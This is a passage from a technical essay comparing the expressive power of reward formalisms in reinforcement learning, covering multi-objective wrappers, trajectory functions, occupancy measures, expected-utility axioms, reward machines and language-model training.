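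Miura proves that suitable rewards exist exactly when no unacceptable policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of those of acceptable policies. The condition is necessary because if several policies all meet a minimum expected return, any policy whose occupancy measure is a weighted average of theirs meets it too. It is sufficient because, for any unacceptable policy outside the set of such averages, some reward and minimum exclude it and admit every acceptable policy. The designer therefore never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies. A single reward is enough only if no weighted average of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures equals a weighted average of those of the unacceptable policies.

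In the one-state environment at γ = 0.9, suppose that the fair coin is acceptable and "always a" and "always b" are not. The fair coin's occupancy measure, (5, 5), is the average of the other two, so with a single reward, any minimum return that accepts the coin also accepts at least one of the other policies. Two rewards can rule out both if one counts a, the other counts b, and the designer requires a return of at least 4 from each.

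If she swaps the labels, so that "always a" and "always b" are acceptable and the fair coin is not, no number of rewards with minimums can separate them, because minimums can only define sets without dents or holes. One reward with an inner wrapper can separate them, such as the negative of the parabola above. An arbitrary function of the expected returns could also reject the fair coin.

Miura also proves that minimums are enough when the listed policies are deterministic, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have the same occupancy measure. This is because the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy is a corner of the set of all occupancy measures, so it cannot be an average of others. For "exclusive or", Miura uses a reward of 1 for one of the two actions and again reverses it to get the second reward, −1 for the same action. Minimums of 2 and −8 then require the discounted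 count of that action to be between 2 and 8.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Two groups of reinforcement learning researchers have argued about whether one reward is enough in a broader sense. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs perception, memory and planning to find and store nuts. Silver and colleagues distinguish their proposal from Sutton's hypothesis that rewards can represent all goals, but they say a scalar reward can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives.

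Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives, and that a vector of rewards is a better model. They accept that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but argue that it is not enough for others, such as social intelligence.

The equivalence theorem does not fully support either side. It requires a wrapper, and Silver and colleagues have the agent maximise a cumulative reward without one. Skalse and Abate proved that, without a wrapper, one Markov reward can replace several only if the rule for combining their expected returns ranks policies as a linear weighting would. However, the rewards in *Reward is enough* need not be Markov, because the environment produces them and may use the whole history to do so. For example, such a reward could be 1 after the second action if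 that action differs from the first. Abel and colleagues attribute their inexpressibility results to the Markov restriction, so those results do not refute Silver and colleagues' claim about goals.

Vamplew and colleagues object that linear weightings miss some good compromises, such as the delivery robot's slow policy, which has returns of (1, 1). If the weights add up to 1, the slow policy always scores 1, while at least one of the two single-district policies, with returns of (4, 0) and (0, 4), scores 2 or more. The objection is much weaker if only averages matter, because a robot that chooses between the districts by coin toss averages (2, 2), which is better for both than (1, 1). The slow policy is attractive only to a designer who cares about both districts within each run. An inner wrapper can express that preference, and if the wrapper is unrestricted, a single reward is enough.

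They also dispute which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues treat multi-objective and risk-sensitive learning as special cases of maximising reward, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover them. Vamplew and colleagues answer that a scalar reward is a vector with one entry, so methods for vectors also handle scalars, but not the reverse. With arbitrary wrappers and a free choice of discount, scalar rewards can express everything that vector rewards can. With increasing or polynomial wrappers they cannot, so Vamplew and colleagues have the stronger argument under limits that a designer might face.

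Some of their other arguments are not about expressive power. An agent that observes several rewards can learn about objectives it isn't currently pursuing, and adapt quickly if its priorities change. An injective scalar return would preserve the same information in principle, but only at the tiny discounts and high precision discussed earlier. They point out that animals have separate drives that work on different timescales, since pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait. They also argue that maximising a single reward would make a highly capable AI system more likely to behave unsafely, which a theorem about expressible rankings cannot settle. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2022) restates this safety argument for readers concerned with AI alignment.

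Vamplew and colleagues also give the example of a lexicographic preference, which ranks options by one objective and uses the next only to break ties. They are right that a scalar value cannot represent some of these preferences. But IMORL has the same problem, because its wrapper outputs a single number however many rewards go into it.

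## Which rankings lie beyond all three, and are they reasonable?

INMR, IMORL and FTR all score each trajectory and then average the scores. A designer can instead average the returns first and then apply a wrapper function to the result. This can produce policy rankings that no function of trajectories can express.

### Averaging before applying the wrapper

With one reward, an outer wrapper h ranks policies by h(E[G]). With k rewards, it ranks them by h(E[G₁], …, E[Gₖ]). Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning call this second quantity the "scalarised expected return", and they call its inner counterpart, E[h(G₁, …, Gₖ)], the "expected scalarised return". (To scalarise is to turn several numbers into one.)

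For the delivery robot that serves two districts, the ranking depends on whether the minimum is the inner or outer wrapper. With the minimum as the inner wrapper, the policy that tosses a coin and serves only the chosen district scored 0, below the slow policy's 1. With the minimum as the outer wrapper, the slow policy still scores 1, but the coin-toss policy scores 2 because each district's return averages 2.

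An outer wrapper h around a single reward is fairly limited. If h is strictly increasing, the ranking is the same as for the plain reward. A wrapper that rises and then falls can change the ranking. In the one-state environment with a reward of 1 for b, the expected return is p/(1−γ), so a wrapper that peaks at half the maximum return ranks the fair coin first.

But policies with the same expected return must tie, whatever h is. In the earlier task of playing a and b in either order, with "wait" added as a third action, a policy's value is 2p_a p_b. Unless all three rewards are equal, the policies with any given expected return form a straight line across the triangle of possible policies. The product p_a p_b varies along every such line through the interior, so no outer wrapper around one reward can express this ranking, although a function of trajectories can.

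### Reaching an outcome with probability at least one half

Suppose the agent chooses once between room A and room B, then stays in that room forever with only one action available. Each policy is described by a single number p, the probability of choosing room A. The designer wants the agent to reach room A with probability at least 1/2 and is otherwise indifferent. All policies with p ≥ 1/2 tie for first, and all others tie for last.

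An outer wrapper can express this ranking. If the reward is 1 for entering room A and 0 for everything else, then E[G] = p. The wrapper h(x) is 1 if x ≥ 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Subramani and colleagues use the same wrapper for the same purpose.

No function of trajectories can do it. The environment has only two possible trajectories, so if f gives them the values f_A and f_B, the value of policy p is

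p f_A + (1−p) f_B,

which is a straight line in p. The policies p = 1/2 and p = 1 must tie, so the line is flat, and p = 0 ties with them too. To make the agent want room A at all, the designer has to set f_A above f_B, and then every increase in p is an improvement.

This proof depends on the agent making the choice only once. In the one-state environment, the agent faces the same choice at every step, and a function of trajectories can express "play b with probability at least 1/2". Let f be 1 if the long-run fraction of b's is at least 1/2, and 0 otherwise. By the law of large numbers, the long-run fraction of b's under policy p equals p with probability 1. The expected value of f is therefore 1 if p ≥ 1/2, and 0 otherwise.

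The same idea works whenever the agent is certain to visit every state infinitely often, whatever its policy. A single run then determines the action probabilities in every state, and f can be any measurable function of them. So a real-valued score for policies can produce an ordering that FTR cannot express only if, under some policy, the agent might visit some state only finitely many times.

### One reward for every transition

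With enough rewards, outer wrappers can express everything that functions of trajectories can. Subramani and colleagues prove this by giving each transition its own reward, which is 1 for that transition and 0 for all others. The |X| expected returns then form the occupancy measure.

For a stationary policy, the occupancy measure determines the action probabilities. Write m(s, a) for the occupancy of action a in state s, added up over the possible next states. Since the policy uses the same probabilities on every visit to s,

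probability of a in s = m(s, a) / (sum of m(s, a′) over all actions a′).

If a state has an occupancy of 2 for action a and 6 for action b, the policy plays a there 2/(2 + 6) = 1/4 of the time. This calculation fails for states that the policy never reaches, but what the policy would do there doesn't affect its trajectories. Together, the action probabilities and the environment determine the whole distribution over trajectories. The discount must be above 0, or the occupancies cover only the first step. The argument doesn't apply to a policy with memory, which may change its action probabilities between visits to a state.

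Now take any function of trajectories f. The average E[f] depends only on the distribution over trajectories, which depends only on the occupancy measure. The designer can therefore define h(m) as the average of f under the policy with occupancy measure m. For "the first two actions differ" in the one-state environment, this gives

h = 2 m(a) m(b) (1−γ)².

At γ = 0.9, the policy p = 0.3 has occupancies of 7 and 3, and the formula gives 0.42, as before. Outer wrappers can also express the threshold, so they are strictly more expressive than FTR when the number of rewards is unlimited.

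Subramani and colleagues point out that so many rewards may be impractical. The earlier grid would need 2,500. However, the designer knows the environment, and with 25 squares and 4 actions, a policy has only 25 × 3 = 75 free probabilities. The occupancy measures lie in a flat space of 75 dimensions, so 75 well-chosen rewards are enough to tell them all apart. With fewer, some different policies would have identical returns, because expected returns are linear in the occupancy measure. With inner wrappers, one reward can encode a complete trajectory in its digits, but that doesn't work here because averaging over runs mixes the digits together.

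### One run or many runs

General-utility Markov decision processes use objectives that are functions of the occupancy measure, which cover tasks such as exploring all states evenly and imitating another policy. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, asked whether it matters how many runs the designer uses to judge a policy. They take K independent runs, average the discounted visit counts, apply a function f to the averages, and take the expected value. With K = 1, the objective is an inner wrapper applied to the counts of a single run, and as K grows, it approaches an outer wrapper.

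In their main example, the agent starts in one state and chooses once between two others, where it stays forever. The counts, multiplied by 1−γ so that they add up to 1, are 1−γ for the starting state and γ for the chosen state. The cost f is the sum of the squared counts, and lower is better. If the agent chooses the first state with probability p, a short calculation gives

expected cost = (1−γ)² + γ² [1 − 2p(1−p)(1 − 1/K)].

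With one run, every policy ties because the term that depends on p vanishes. With two or more, the fair coin ranks first. At γ = 0.9, always choosing the same state has a cost of 0.82 for any number of runs K, while the fair coin has a cost of 0.82 with one run, about 0.62 with two, 0.46 with ten and 0.415 in the limit. Santos and colleagues prove that for strongly convex costs, the gap between K runs and infinitely many is at least a constant times the variance of the counts, divided by K. In this example, the gap equals that bound.

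The threshold for room A is different. Suppose a batch of 101 runs passes if more than half of them end in room A. A policy with p = 0.6 passes about 98% of the time and one with p = 0.4 about 2%, which is close to the ranking the designer wanted. But a policy with p = 0.5 passes only half the time, and the chance of passing keeps rising up to p = 1, so no finite batch scored this way produces the threshold's exact ties.

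Santos and colleagues trace the distinction to a 1970 textbook by Derman. They report that Mutti and colleagues (2023) showed, for runs of fixed length, that the usual objective implicitly assumes infinitely many runs, and suggested that the difference fades when runs are infinitely long. Santos and colleagues find that this depends on how one counts visits. Discounted counts give most of the weight to early steps, so the randomness doesn't average out even over an infinite run. For a fair coin in the one-state environment, the discounted share of b's in a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.035 at γ = 0.99.

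With long-run average counts, the difference disappears if f is continuous and bounded and the agent always ends up circulating among the same set of states. It can persist if a run may get stuck in one of several separate parts of the environment. Their simulations of three small environments agree with this. As the discount approached 1, the difference disappeared in two environments but not in the third, which had two absorbing states. It disappeared there too when they added a little noise that let the agent move from any state to any other.

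These results compare the same f applied before and after averaging, so a gap alone doesn't show that FTR can't express a ranking. In the one-state environment, a cost such as the sum of squares produces a gap at every discount above 0, yet a different function of the trajectory gives the same ranking as applying f after averaging. When the agent chooses only once, no function of the trajectory gives that ranking, because its expected value is always linear in p.

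Later work focuses on the single run, since an agent often gets only one. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning*, recast the one-run problem as an equivalent ordinary decision process. Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, also account for the agent's attitude to risk. Their example is a robot that should explore three rooms evenly but may break down on the way into the third. A cautious robot alternates between the first two rooms, while a bold one attempts the third and does either better or much worse.

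To compare the two, they use the entropic risk measure,

(1/β) ln E[exp(βz)],

where z is the cost of a single run and a larger β means more caution. It has an outer wrapper, the logarithm, around an average of exponentials. But the logarithm is strictly increasing, so it has no effect on the ranking, and the designer could rank policies by E[exp(βz)] instead. Since z is a function of the trajectory, this kind of caution stays within FTR.

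### A ranking that no numerical score can represent

Outer wrappers cannot express every ordering either, because h still gives each policy a real number. Suppose the agent chooses once among three rooms, a, b and c, with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. The designer ranks policies lexicographically, preferring the one with the higher p_a, however small the difference, and comparing p_b only if the values of p_a are equal.

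No real-valued function V of policies can represent it:

1. For each x between 0 and 1 (but not equal to either), take two policies with p_a = x. One has p_b = 0, and the other has p_b = 1−x.
2. The second policy is better, so V leaves a gap between their values.
3. If y is greater than x, both policies with p_a = y beat both policies with p_a = x. The gaps for different values of x therefore don't overlap.
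4. Every gap contains a rational number (a fraction), and gaps that don't overlap contain different ones. But there are more real numbers x than there are fractions, so this is impossible.

The designer can still state the ordering by comparing lists of expected returns without turning them into a single number. Subramani and colleagues treat this as a separate formalism, generalised outer multi-objective RL. They use lexicographic orderings to show that it can express rankings that no function from policies to real numbers can.

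### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

It is worth asking whether anyone should want these extra rankings. A classic theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, from their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, helps to answer this. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. Subramani and colleagues apply it to environments with finitely many possible trajectories, so that each policy produces a lottery over trajectories. There are three axioms:

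- **Total preorder.** The preferences compare every pair of lotteries, and they are transitive.
- **Continuity.** If L₁ is better than L₂ and L₂ is better than L₃, then some mixture of L₁ and L₃ is better than L₂, and some other mixture of them is worse. (Both mixtures give L₁ and L₃ positive probability.)
- **Independence.** L₁ is better than L₂ exactly when a mixture of L₁ and L₃ is better than the same mixture of L₂ and L₃, whatever L₃ is and whatever positive weight L₁ and L₂ receive.

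By the theorem, preferences satisfy all three axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some function u of the outcomes. When the outcomes are trajectories, this is the FTR formalism with f = u.

Any ranking by expected value satisfies the axioms. To prove the converse, we construct u from a ranking that satisfies them. Take the best and worst trajectories, and suppose they don't tie. For any other trajectory ξ, continuity ensures that some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as ξ. Let u(ξ) be the probability of the best trajectory in that gamble. By independence, we can replace each trajectory in a lottery with its equivalent gamble without making the lottery better or worse. The result is a single gamble in which the best trajectory has probability E[u] and the worst has the rest, so lotteries with a higher E[u] are better.

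The two examples break different axioms. The threshold ranking breaks independence. It ranks reaching room A for certain above reaching room B for certain. If each of these outcomes gets a weight of 0.4 and the remaining 0.6 goes to room B, the probabilities of reaching room A become 0.4 and 0. Both are below 1/2, so the two mixtures tie. The threshold ranking satisfies continuity only because that axiom applies when there are at least three distinct levels of preference, and this ranking has two.

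The lexicographic ordering satisfies independence, because mixing a third lottery into both lotteries being compared shrinks the differences in p_a and p_b without changing their signs. It breaks continuity because room a is better than room b and room b is better than room c, but any mixture of rooms a and c with a positive probability of room a, even one in a billion, is better than getting room b for certain.

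The axioms are about mixing lotteries, which may differ from mixing action probabilities. In the one-state environment, a policy that tosses a fair coin at every step does better than both "always a" and "always b" on the task "the first two actions differ". This doesn't violate independence, because the fair-coin policy is not an equal mixture of the two lotteries. An equal mixture would toss the coin once and then repeat the same action forever, which always fails. When the agent makes only one choice, the two kinds of mixing are the same.

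Stationary policies often can't produce every lottery over trajectories, so a policy ordering may leave some lotteries unranked. In that case, the theorem implies only that if FTR cannot express the policy ordering, every extension of that ordering to all lotteries over the finite set of trajectories must break continuity or independence. This assumes that policies tie if they produce the same lottery, which seems reasonable because they differ only in states they never reach.

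### Is it reasonable to break independence?

Subramani and colleagues wonder whether going beyond FTR offers much benefit. If we should judge policies by the trajectories they produce, and our preferences should satisfy continuity and independence, then FTR can express every reasonable ranking in environments with finitely many trajectories.

The case for independence is that events that could have happened but didn't should not affect which choice is better now. Suppose that before the agent chooses a room, a random event sends it straight to room A half the time. That alone meets the threshold, so what the agent chooses in the other half of cases doesn't affect the policy's ranking. If the event instead sends the agent to room B 60% of the time, the policy cannot meet the threshold, and again the choice doesn't affect the ranking. Either way, the event is over by the time the agent chooses,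 and a designer who cares about reaching room A would presumably still want the agent to try.

A worse violation occurs when a cautious designer ranks policies by average return minus twice the return's variance. If a run earns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the score is p − 2p(1−p), which is 0 at p = 0 and −0.125 at p = 1/4. She therefore prefers a certain return of 0 to a gamble that never returns less than 0 and sometimes returns more. No increasing inner wrapper can produce this mistake, because it would score every run of the gamble at least as highly as a return of 0.

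Fairness provides the strongest reason to accept a violation of independence. Suppose a robot has one dose of medicine and two patients with equal claims to it. Many people would prefer the robot to toss a coin rather than always favour the first patient, even though only one patient gets the dose either way. If always choosing the first patient ties with always choosing the second, independence requires the coin toss to tie with both. Economists have long argued over cases like this.

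A defender of independence can reply that the trajectory records whom the robot chose, but not that each patient had a fair chance. If the environment had an explicit coin-tossing action, the run "toss the coin, then treat the first patient" would differ from "treat the first patient", and a function of trajectories could value it more highly. This explanation of why the coin toss is better seems right to me, but it requires a new environment, and the definition of expressive power holds the environment fixed.

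Other violations arise because the designer isn't judging single runs. A company that operates 10,000 robots may reasonably set a pass mark for the fraction that succeed, and an outer wrapper is a convenient approximation of this standard. The company's preferences could satisfy independence if we treated the history of the whole fleet as one outcome. Someone building a traffic simulation may want a simulated driver to turn left half the time, because real drivers do. That goal is a property of the policy, so no single turn is right or wrong.

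A more general defence is that the argument about the random event assumes the agent reconsiders its objective partway through a run. A designer who ranks whole policies does so once, before the run starts, and the agent then follows the chosen policy without deciding whether the threshold still gives it a reason to try. This removes the inconsistency between earlier and later choices, but it doesn't make the indifference any more attractive.

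So independence seems a reasonable demand when the designer cares about what happens in each run, and the threshold is hard to defend in that case. Independence is much less compelling when her goal concerns many runs together or the policy's own probabilities, as in imitation and simulation.

### Is it reasonable to break continuity?

Lexicographic orderings appeal to designers who want to put safety strictly ahead of speed. Taken literally, such an ordering is extreme. If avoiding collisions comes first, lowering the chance of a collision from one in a billion to one in two billion outweighs any gain in speed. When action probabilities can vary continuously, two policies nearly always differ at least slightly on the first objective, so the second hardly ever matters.

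The designer could decide to ignore small differences, but this can produce cycles. Suppose that she ignores differences in p_a below 0.01, and compares three policies:

| Policy | p_a | p_b |
|---|---|---|
| π₁ | 0.500 | 0.3 |
| π₂ | 0.508 | 0.2 |
| π₃ | 0.516 | 0.1 |

She prefers π₁ to π₂ and π₂ to π₃, because in each case the values of p_a are close and the first policy has the higher p_b. But she prefers π₃ to π₁, because its p_a is higher by 0.016. These preferences form a cycle, so they are no longer a policy ordering. A fixed cutoff, such as treating every p_a above 0.99 as equally good, avoids the cycle but violates independence, as the threshold for room A did.

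An ordinary reward is often good enough. If room a earns 1 on entry, room b earns 0.001 and room c earns 0, then any difference in p_a greater than 0.001 outweighs every possible difference in p_b. A designer who needs more precision can make the second reward smaller. She therefore loses little by giving up exact lexicographic priority, and the second goal then has some influence on the objective.

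### From expected utility to Markov rewards

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms yield a function of whole trajectories, which is far more general than a Markov reward. As Subramani and colleagues report, three papers add further axioms to narrow this function: *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* by Pitis (2019), *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* by Bowling and colleagues (2022). Their axioms differ slightly, but all three papers derive a Markov reward with a discount that may depend on the transition.

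One simple axiom that leads to this result is that the past should not affect how the designer ranks possible futures. Let t be a transition, and let A and B be lotteries over what happens next. The axiom requires that A is at least as good as B exactly when "t, then A" is at least as good as "t, then B".

Suppose that preferences over lotteries have an expected utility u, and that they satisfy this axiom. For a fixed transition t, we now have two ways to score a future ξ: its own utility u(ξ), and the utility u(t, ξ) of the run in which t comes first. Both rank all lotteries over futures in the same way. As with two rewards that order all stochastic policies identically, the scores can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Call the factor γ(t) and the constant r(t). Then

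u(t, ξ) = r(t) + γ(t) u(ξ).

Applying this repeatedly to a trajectory with transitions x₀, x₁, x₂, … gives

u = r(x₀) + γ(x₀) r(x₁) + γ(x₀)γ(x₁) r(x₂) + …,

provided that the product of the discounts shrinks to 0 and u is bounded. This is a discounted return, except that each transition has its own discount. The factor γ(t) measures how much the difference between two futures still matters after t. To get an ordinary Markov reward, it has to be the same number, below 1, for every transition, which is a further requirement.

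The task "the first two actions differ" satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms but not this one. A future that starts with b is better than one that starts with a if the first action was a, and worse if it was b. Breaking the axiom doesn't seem unreasonable, since the second action in this task should depend on the first.

Risk aversion can break it too. Suppose a designer takes the square root of the total return, and the agent faces the earlier choice between a certain 5 and an even gamble on 11 or 0. If the agent has earned nothing, the certain 5 scores higher, as before. If it has already earned 100, the gamble scores slightly higher, about 10.27 against 10.25. Many people take more risks when they are richer, and an axiom that forbids this is much harder to accept as a condition of rationality than transitivity is.

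If the discount can vary, a Markov reward can express one of the earlier tasks, "never leave". Suppose the reward is −1 for leaving the start state and 0 for everything else, and the discount for staying is exactly 1. The penalty for leaving is then the same however late it comes, so a run earns −1 if the agent ever leaves and 0 if it never does. Every policy with a positive chance of leaving at each step therefore has an expected return of −1, and these policies all tie below the one that always stays. No Markov reward with a constant discount below 1 can produce this ordering. Subramani and colleagues assume a constant discount throughout and leave the comparison with transition-dependent discounts to future work.

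## Does the answer change when policies or states carry memory?

A stationary policy succeeds at the task "the first two actions differ" at most half the time, but an agent that remembers its first action can succeed every time. Such an agent follows a history-dependent policy, in which the probability of each action can depend on all earlier states and actions as well as the current state. Stationary policies are the special case where it depends only on the current state. Subramani and colleagues restrict their main results to stationary policies, but they discuss in an appendix which ones hold without that restriction.

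INMR, IMORL and FTR remain equivalent when policies have memory. With an injective return, the wrapper gives every trajectory the value f(ξ), so the two objectives have the same average under any distribution over trajectories, whatever kind of policy produced it.

Markov rewards also remain weaker than the other three formalisms when policies can depend on history. Suppose some FTR objective ranks the stationary policies in a way that no Markov reward can. The same objective also ranks the history-dependent policies, which include the stationary ones. A Markov reward that matched this larger ranking would also match the ranking of the stationary policies, which is impossible. The argument works for any two formalisms, so every proof that one cannot express another for stationary policies also holds for history-dependent policies.

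### Collisions between runs become collisions between policies

In the one-state environment, an agent with memory can follow any fixed list of actions, so for every run, some policy always produces it. If two runs have the same return, the policies that always produce them must tie.

Errors on individual runs therefore matter more than before. The parabolic wrapper ranked stationary policies correctly for the fair-coin task, but it scored the run "a twice, then b forever", which fails, above "a once, then b forever", which succeeds. These two runs are now policies, so the wrapper no longer ranks all policies correctly.

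For stationary policies, it is an open question whether the three formalisms are equally expressive when they must share an ordinary discount. With memory, they are not. If there is one state with four actions, and f gives every run a different value, then no two policies that follow different fixed lists of actions can tie.

- If γ is at least 1/4, every single reward gives some two runs the same return, so INMR cannot express this ranking.
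- If γ is below 1/2, two rewards can identify every action, so IMORL can express it.
- If γ is at least 1/2, some pairs of runs have the same discounted count of every action. IMORL must then give them the same score, however many rewards it uses.

At γ = 1/3, for example, IMORL is strictly more expressive than INMR in this environment, and at γ = 0.9 FTR is strictly more expressive than both. So the equivalence for policies with memory depends on the designer being free to choose a small γ.

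### Equal occupancy measures, different behaviour

The results about outer wrappers fare worse. They relied on the fact that a stationary policy's occupancy measure determines its distribution over trajectories. Three policies in the one-state environment show how this fails with memory:

| Policy | Probability of b at each step | Chance that the first two actions differ |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 1/2 | 1/2 |
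| Toss once, then repeat the same action forever | 1/2 | 0 |
| Toss once, then alternate forever | 1/2 | 1 |

All three policies have the same occupancy measure at every discount, and at γ = 0.9 it is (5, 5). They therefore have the same expected return under every reward, so an outer wrapper must rank them equally however many rewards it combines. A function of trajectories can give them scores of 1/2, 0 and 1. For stationary policies, outer wrappers with enough rewards could express everything that FTR can. With memory, each can express rankings that the other cannot, since FTR can separate these three policies but still cannot express the threshold "reach room A with probability at least one half", which outer wrappers can.

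Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* that, with discounting, every history-dependent policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupancy measure. The earlier formula for turning occupancies into action probabilities gives this counterpart. In their example, one action continues the run and the other ends it. Suppose a policy always continues once and then stops. At γ = 0.9, its occupancies are 1 for continuing and 0.9 for stopping, so its stationary counterpart continues with probability 1/1.9, or about 0.53. The original policy always takes two actions, but its counterpart stops immediately about 47% of the time.

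(Laroche and his coauthors thought that the simplest version of the theorem had appeared only in unpublished lecture notes, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) attributes a version of it to a 2012 paper by Feinberg and Rothblum.)

It follows that memory can never raise the best expected return under an ordinary reward, although it can raise the best value under FTR.

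Subramani and colleagues give a table of which formalisms can express which others for history-dependent policies, but leave 34 of the 272 comparisons between different formalisms blank. Every blank concerns what one of four formalisms can express: outer multi-objective RL, its generalised version, functions of occupancy measures, or orderings of occupancy measures. Subramani and colleagues showed that orderings of occupancy measures can no longer express FTR. The three coin-tossing policies show that the other three formalisms can't either. Since INMR and IMORL are equivalent to FTR, this fills in nine of the blanks.

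Discounting guarantees that every policy has an occupancy measure, but long-run average frequencies may never converge if the agent has memory. For example, if the agent takes action a for 1 step, b for 10, a for 100, b for 1,000 and so on, the share of steps spent on b swings between about 9% and 91% forever. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) uses long-run averages, so it defines occupancy measures only for policies whose frequencies converge.

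### Reward machines

The designer can also put memory into the objective with a reward machine, a finite automaton that runs alongside the environment. After each environment transition, a fixed rule updates the machine's state, and the move between machine states determines the reward function for that step. The policy's value is still its expected discounted return.

This machine expresses "the first two actions differ":

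| Machine state | If the agent plays a | If the agent plays b |
|---|---|---|
| Start | reward 0, go to "first was a" | reward 0, go to "first was b" |
| First was a | reward 0, go to "done" | reward 1, go to "done" |
| First was b | reward 1, go to "done" | reward 0, go to "done" |
| Done | reward 0, stay | reward 0, stay |

The reward comes at the second step, so a successful run has a return of γ and any other run has a return of 0. Every policy's value is therefore γ times its chance of success, with or without memory.

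Subramani and colleagues use a smaller machine for the two-state "exclusive or" task, with no "done" state and a reward of 1 whenever an action differs from the one before. In the one-state environment, its value for stationary policy p is 2p(1−p)γ/(1−γ), which again gives the fair-coin ranking. The two machines rank policies with memory differently. At γ = 0.9, the smaller machine gives 0.9 to "a once, then b forever" and 9 to alternating forever, although both policies always succeed at the original task.

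*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) uses an automaton to show the agent the structure of its reward function, so that the agent can learn from fewer attempts. One way to use this structure is to pair each environment state with each automaton state. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020) calls the result a "Reward Product MDP". The reward is Markov in this larger environment, and a stationary policy there can play a first and then b, because its actions can depend on the automaton's state. Subramani and colleagues, by contrast, keep the environment fixed, so the automaton's memory affects only the reward and a stationary policy cannot use it.

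Reward machines can express everything that Markov rewards can, since a machine with one state is an ordinary reward function. They can also express "exclusive or", which Markov rewards cannot. FTR can express everything that reward machines can, because a trajectory determines every machine state and therefore the return.

FTR is also strictly more expressive than finite machines. A finite machine has only finitely many different rewards, so its rewards are bounded, and the earlier proof that no discounted reward can express "never leave" applies unchanged.

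With history-dependent policies, a reward machine also fails on some continuous objectives. In an environment with one state, the machine state determines how the objective ranks all possible futures. A machine with n states therefore has at most n such rankings. Now take the cautious wrapper h(G) = G − G²/8, with γ = 0.5 and three actions that pay 0, 1 and 2. Suppose the agent has earned nothing for t steps, and let F be the return that the rest of the run would have on its own. The whole run scores

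γᵗ (F − γᵗF²/8).

The coefficient of F² inside the brackets is 1/8 at the start and halves with each step. Each value corresponds to a different attitude to risk, so the ranking of some gambles over futures changes with it. The objective therefore requires infinitely many rankings, and no finite machine can express it.

For stationary policies, a machine with five states is enough to express the same objective. The average score we found earlier was 2μ − q/6 − μ²/3, where μ is the average reward per step and q is the average of its square. If r₀ and r₁ are the first two rewards, the quantity 2r₀ − r₀²/6 − r₀r₁/3 has the same average, so the machine only has to record r₀ and then give this quantity as the reward at the second step.

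Classical reward machines also cannot represent noisy rewards, because they output fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) points out this limitation and introduces machines that can represent such rewards. This matters for learning a machine from data, but it allows no new policy orderings if the average reward for each move is fixed, because replacing a noisy reward with its average leaves every expected return unchanged.

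### Making the whole history the state

Suppose every run ends after T steps, and let the state be the complete history so far. Set the reward to zero until the last step, where it equals f(ξ). This reward is Markov because the last state and action contain the whole run. Discounting multiplies the final reward by γᵀ⁻¹ in every run, which does not affect the ranking.

A stationary policy in this larger environment is a history-dependent policy in the original one. An ordinary reward in the larger environment therefore ranks the original environment's history-dependent policies exactly as FTR does. The earlier proofs still hold, because expressive power is defined by comparing objectives within a fixed environment. The three coin-tossing policies also have different occupancy measures in the larger environment. A run visits each history at most once, so the occupancy of its final transition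 is the run's probability times γᵀ⁻¹.

The price is the number of states. If there are k actions and no randomness in the environment, the number of histories before the last action is

1 + k + k² + … + kᵀ⁻¹ = (kᵀ − 1)/(k − 1),

and the designer adds one final state. For two actions and two steps this gives four states, which are the four states of the first reward machine. For 4 actions and 20 steps it gives about 3.7 × 10¹¹. Chance makes the growth faster. In the grid with 25 squares, if every move can lead to every square, each step multiplies the number of histories by 100, so a run of 10 steps needs about 10¹⁸ states.

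A reward machine can be much smaller than the tree of histories because it merges histories that are equivalent for the task. In the earlier task of playing b an even number of times in the first 20 actions, tracking the full history requires 2²⁰ states, or about a million. A machine needs only the step number and whether the count so far is even or odd, which takes 40 states. If the task follows no pattern, the machine can merge few histories and is nearly as large as the tree.

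This method also works only if the run has a last step. In "never leave", success depends on the whole infinite run, so there is no step at which the designer could reward it.

### Language models already have history as their state

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) describe this as a decision process in *From r to Q*. The state is the prompt and the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the environment appends that token to the text. A special end token finishes the answer.

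Developers commonly train such models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first use people's comparisons of complete answers to learn a score for each answer, and then train the model to write answers that score well. Rafailov and colleagues point to a mismatch between the score, which treats the answer as a single action, and the training algorithm, which works token by token and receives the score at the last token.

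The two views agree on expressive power. The final state contains the prompt and the whole answer, so any score that depends only on them is already a Markov reward. The designer can penalise a contradiction between the first and last sentences without adding any memory. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, but the designer doesn't have to list them because the scoring model computes the score from the text.

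Discounting reduces the final score more for longer answers. With γ = 0.99, a score that arrives at the 500th token counts for less than 1% of its value. Rafailov and colleagues note that this kind of training typically uses no discount, which is harmless when answer length is limited. A designer who did use a discount could offset it by dividing the score by the right power of γ, because the state includes the tokens written so far and therefore their number.

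The score doesn't have to arrive all at once. Let Φ be any number assigned to each partial text, equal to 0 once the answer is complete, and add

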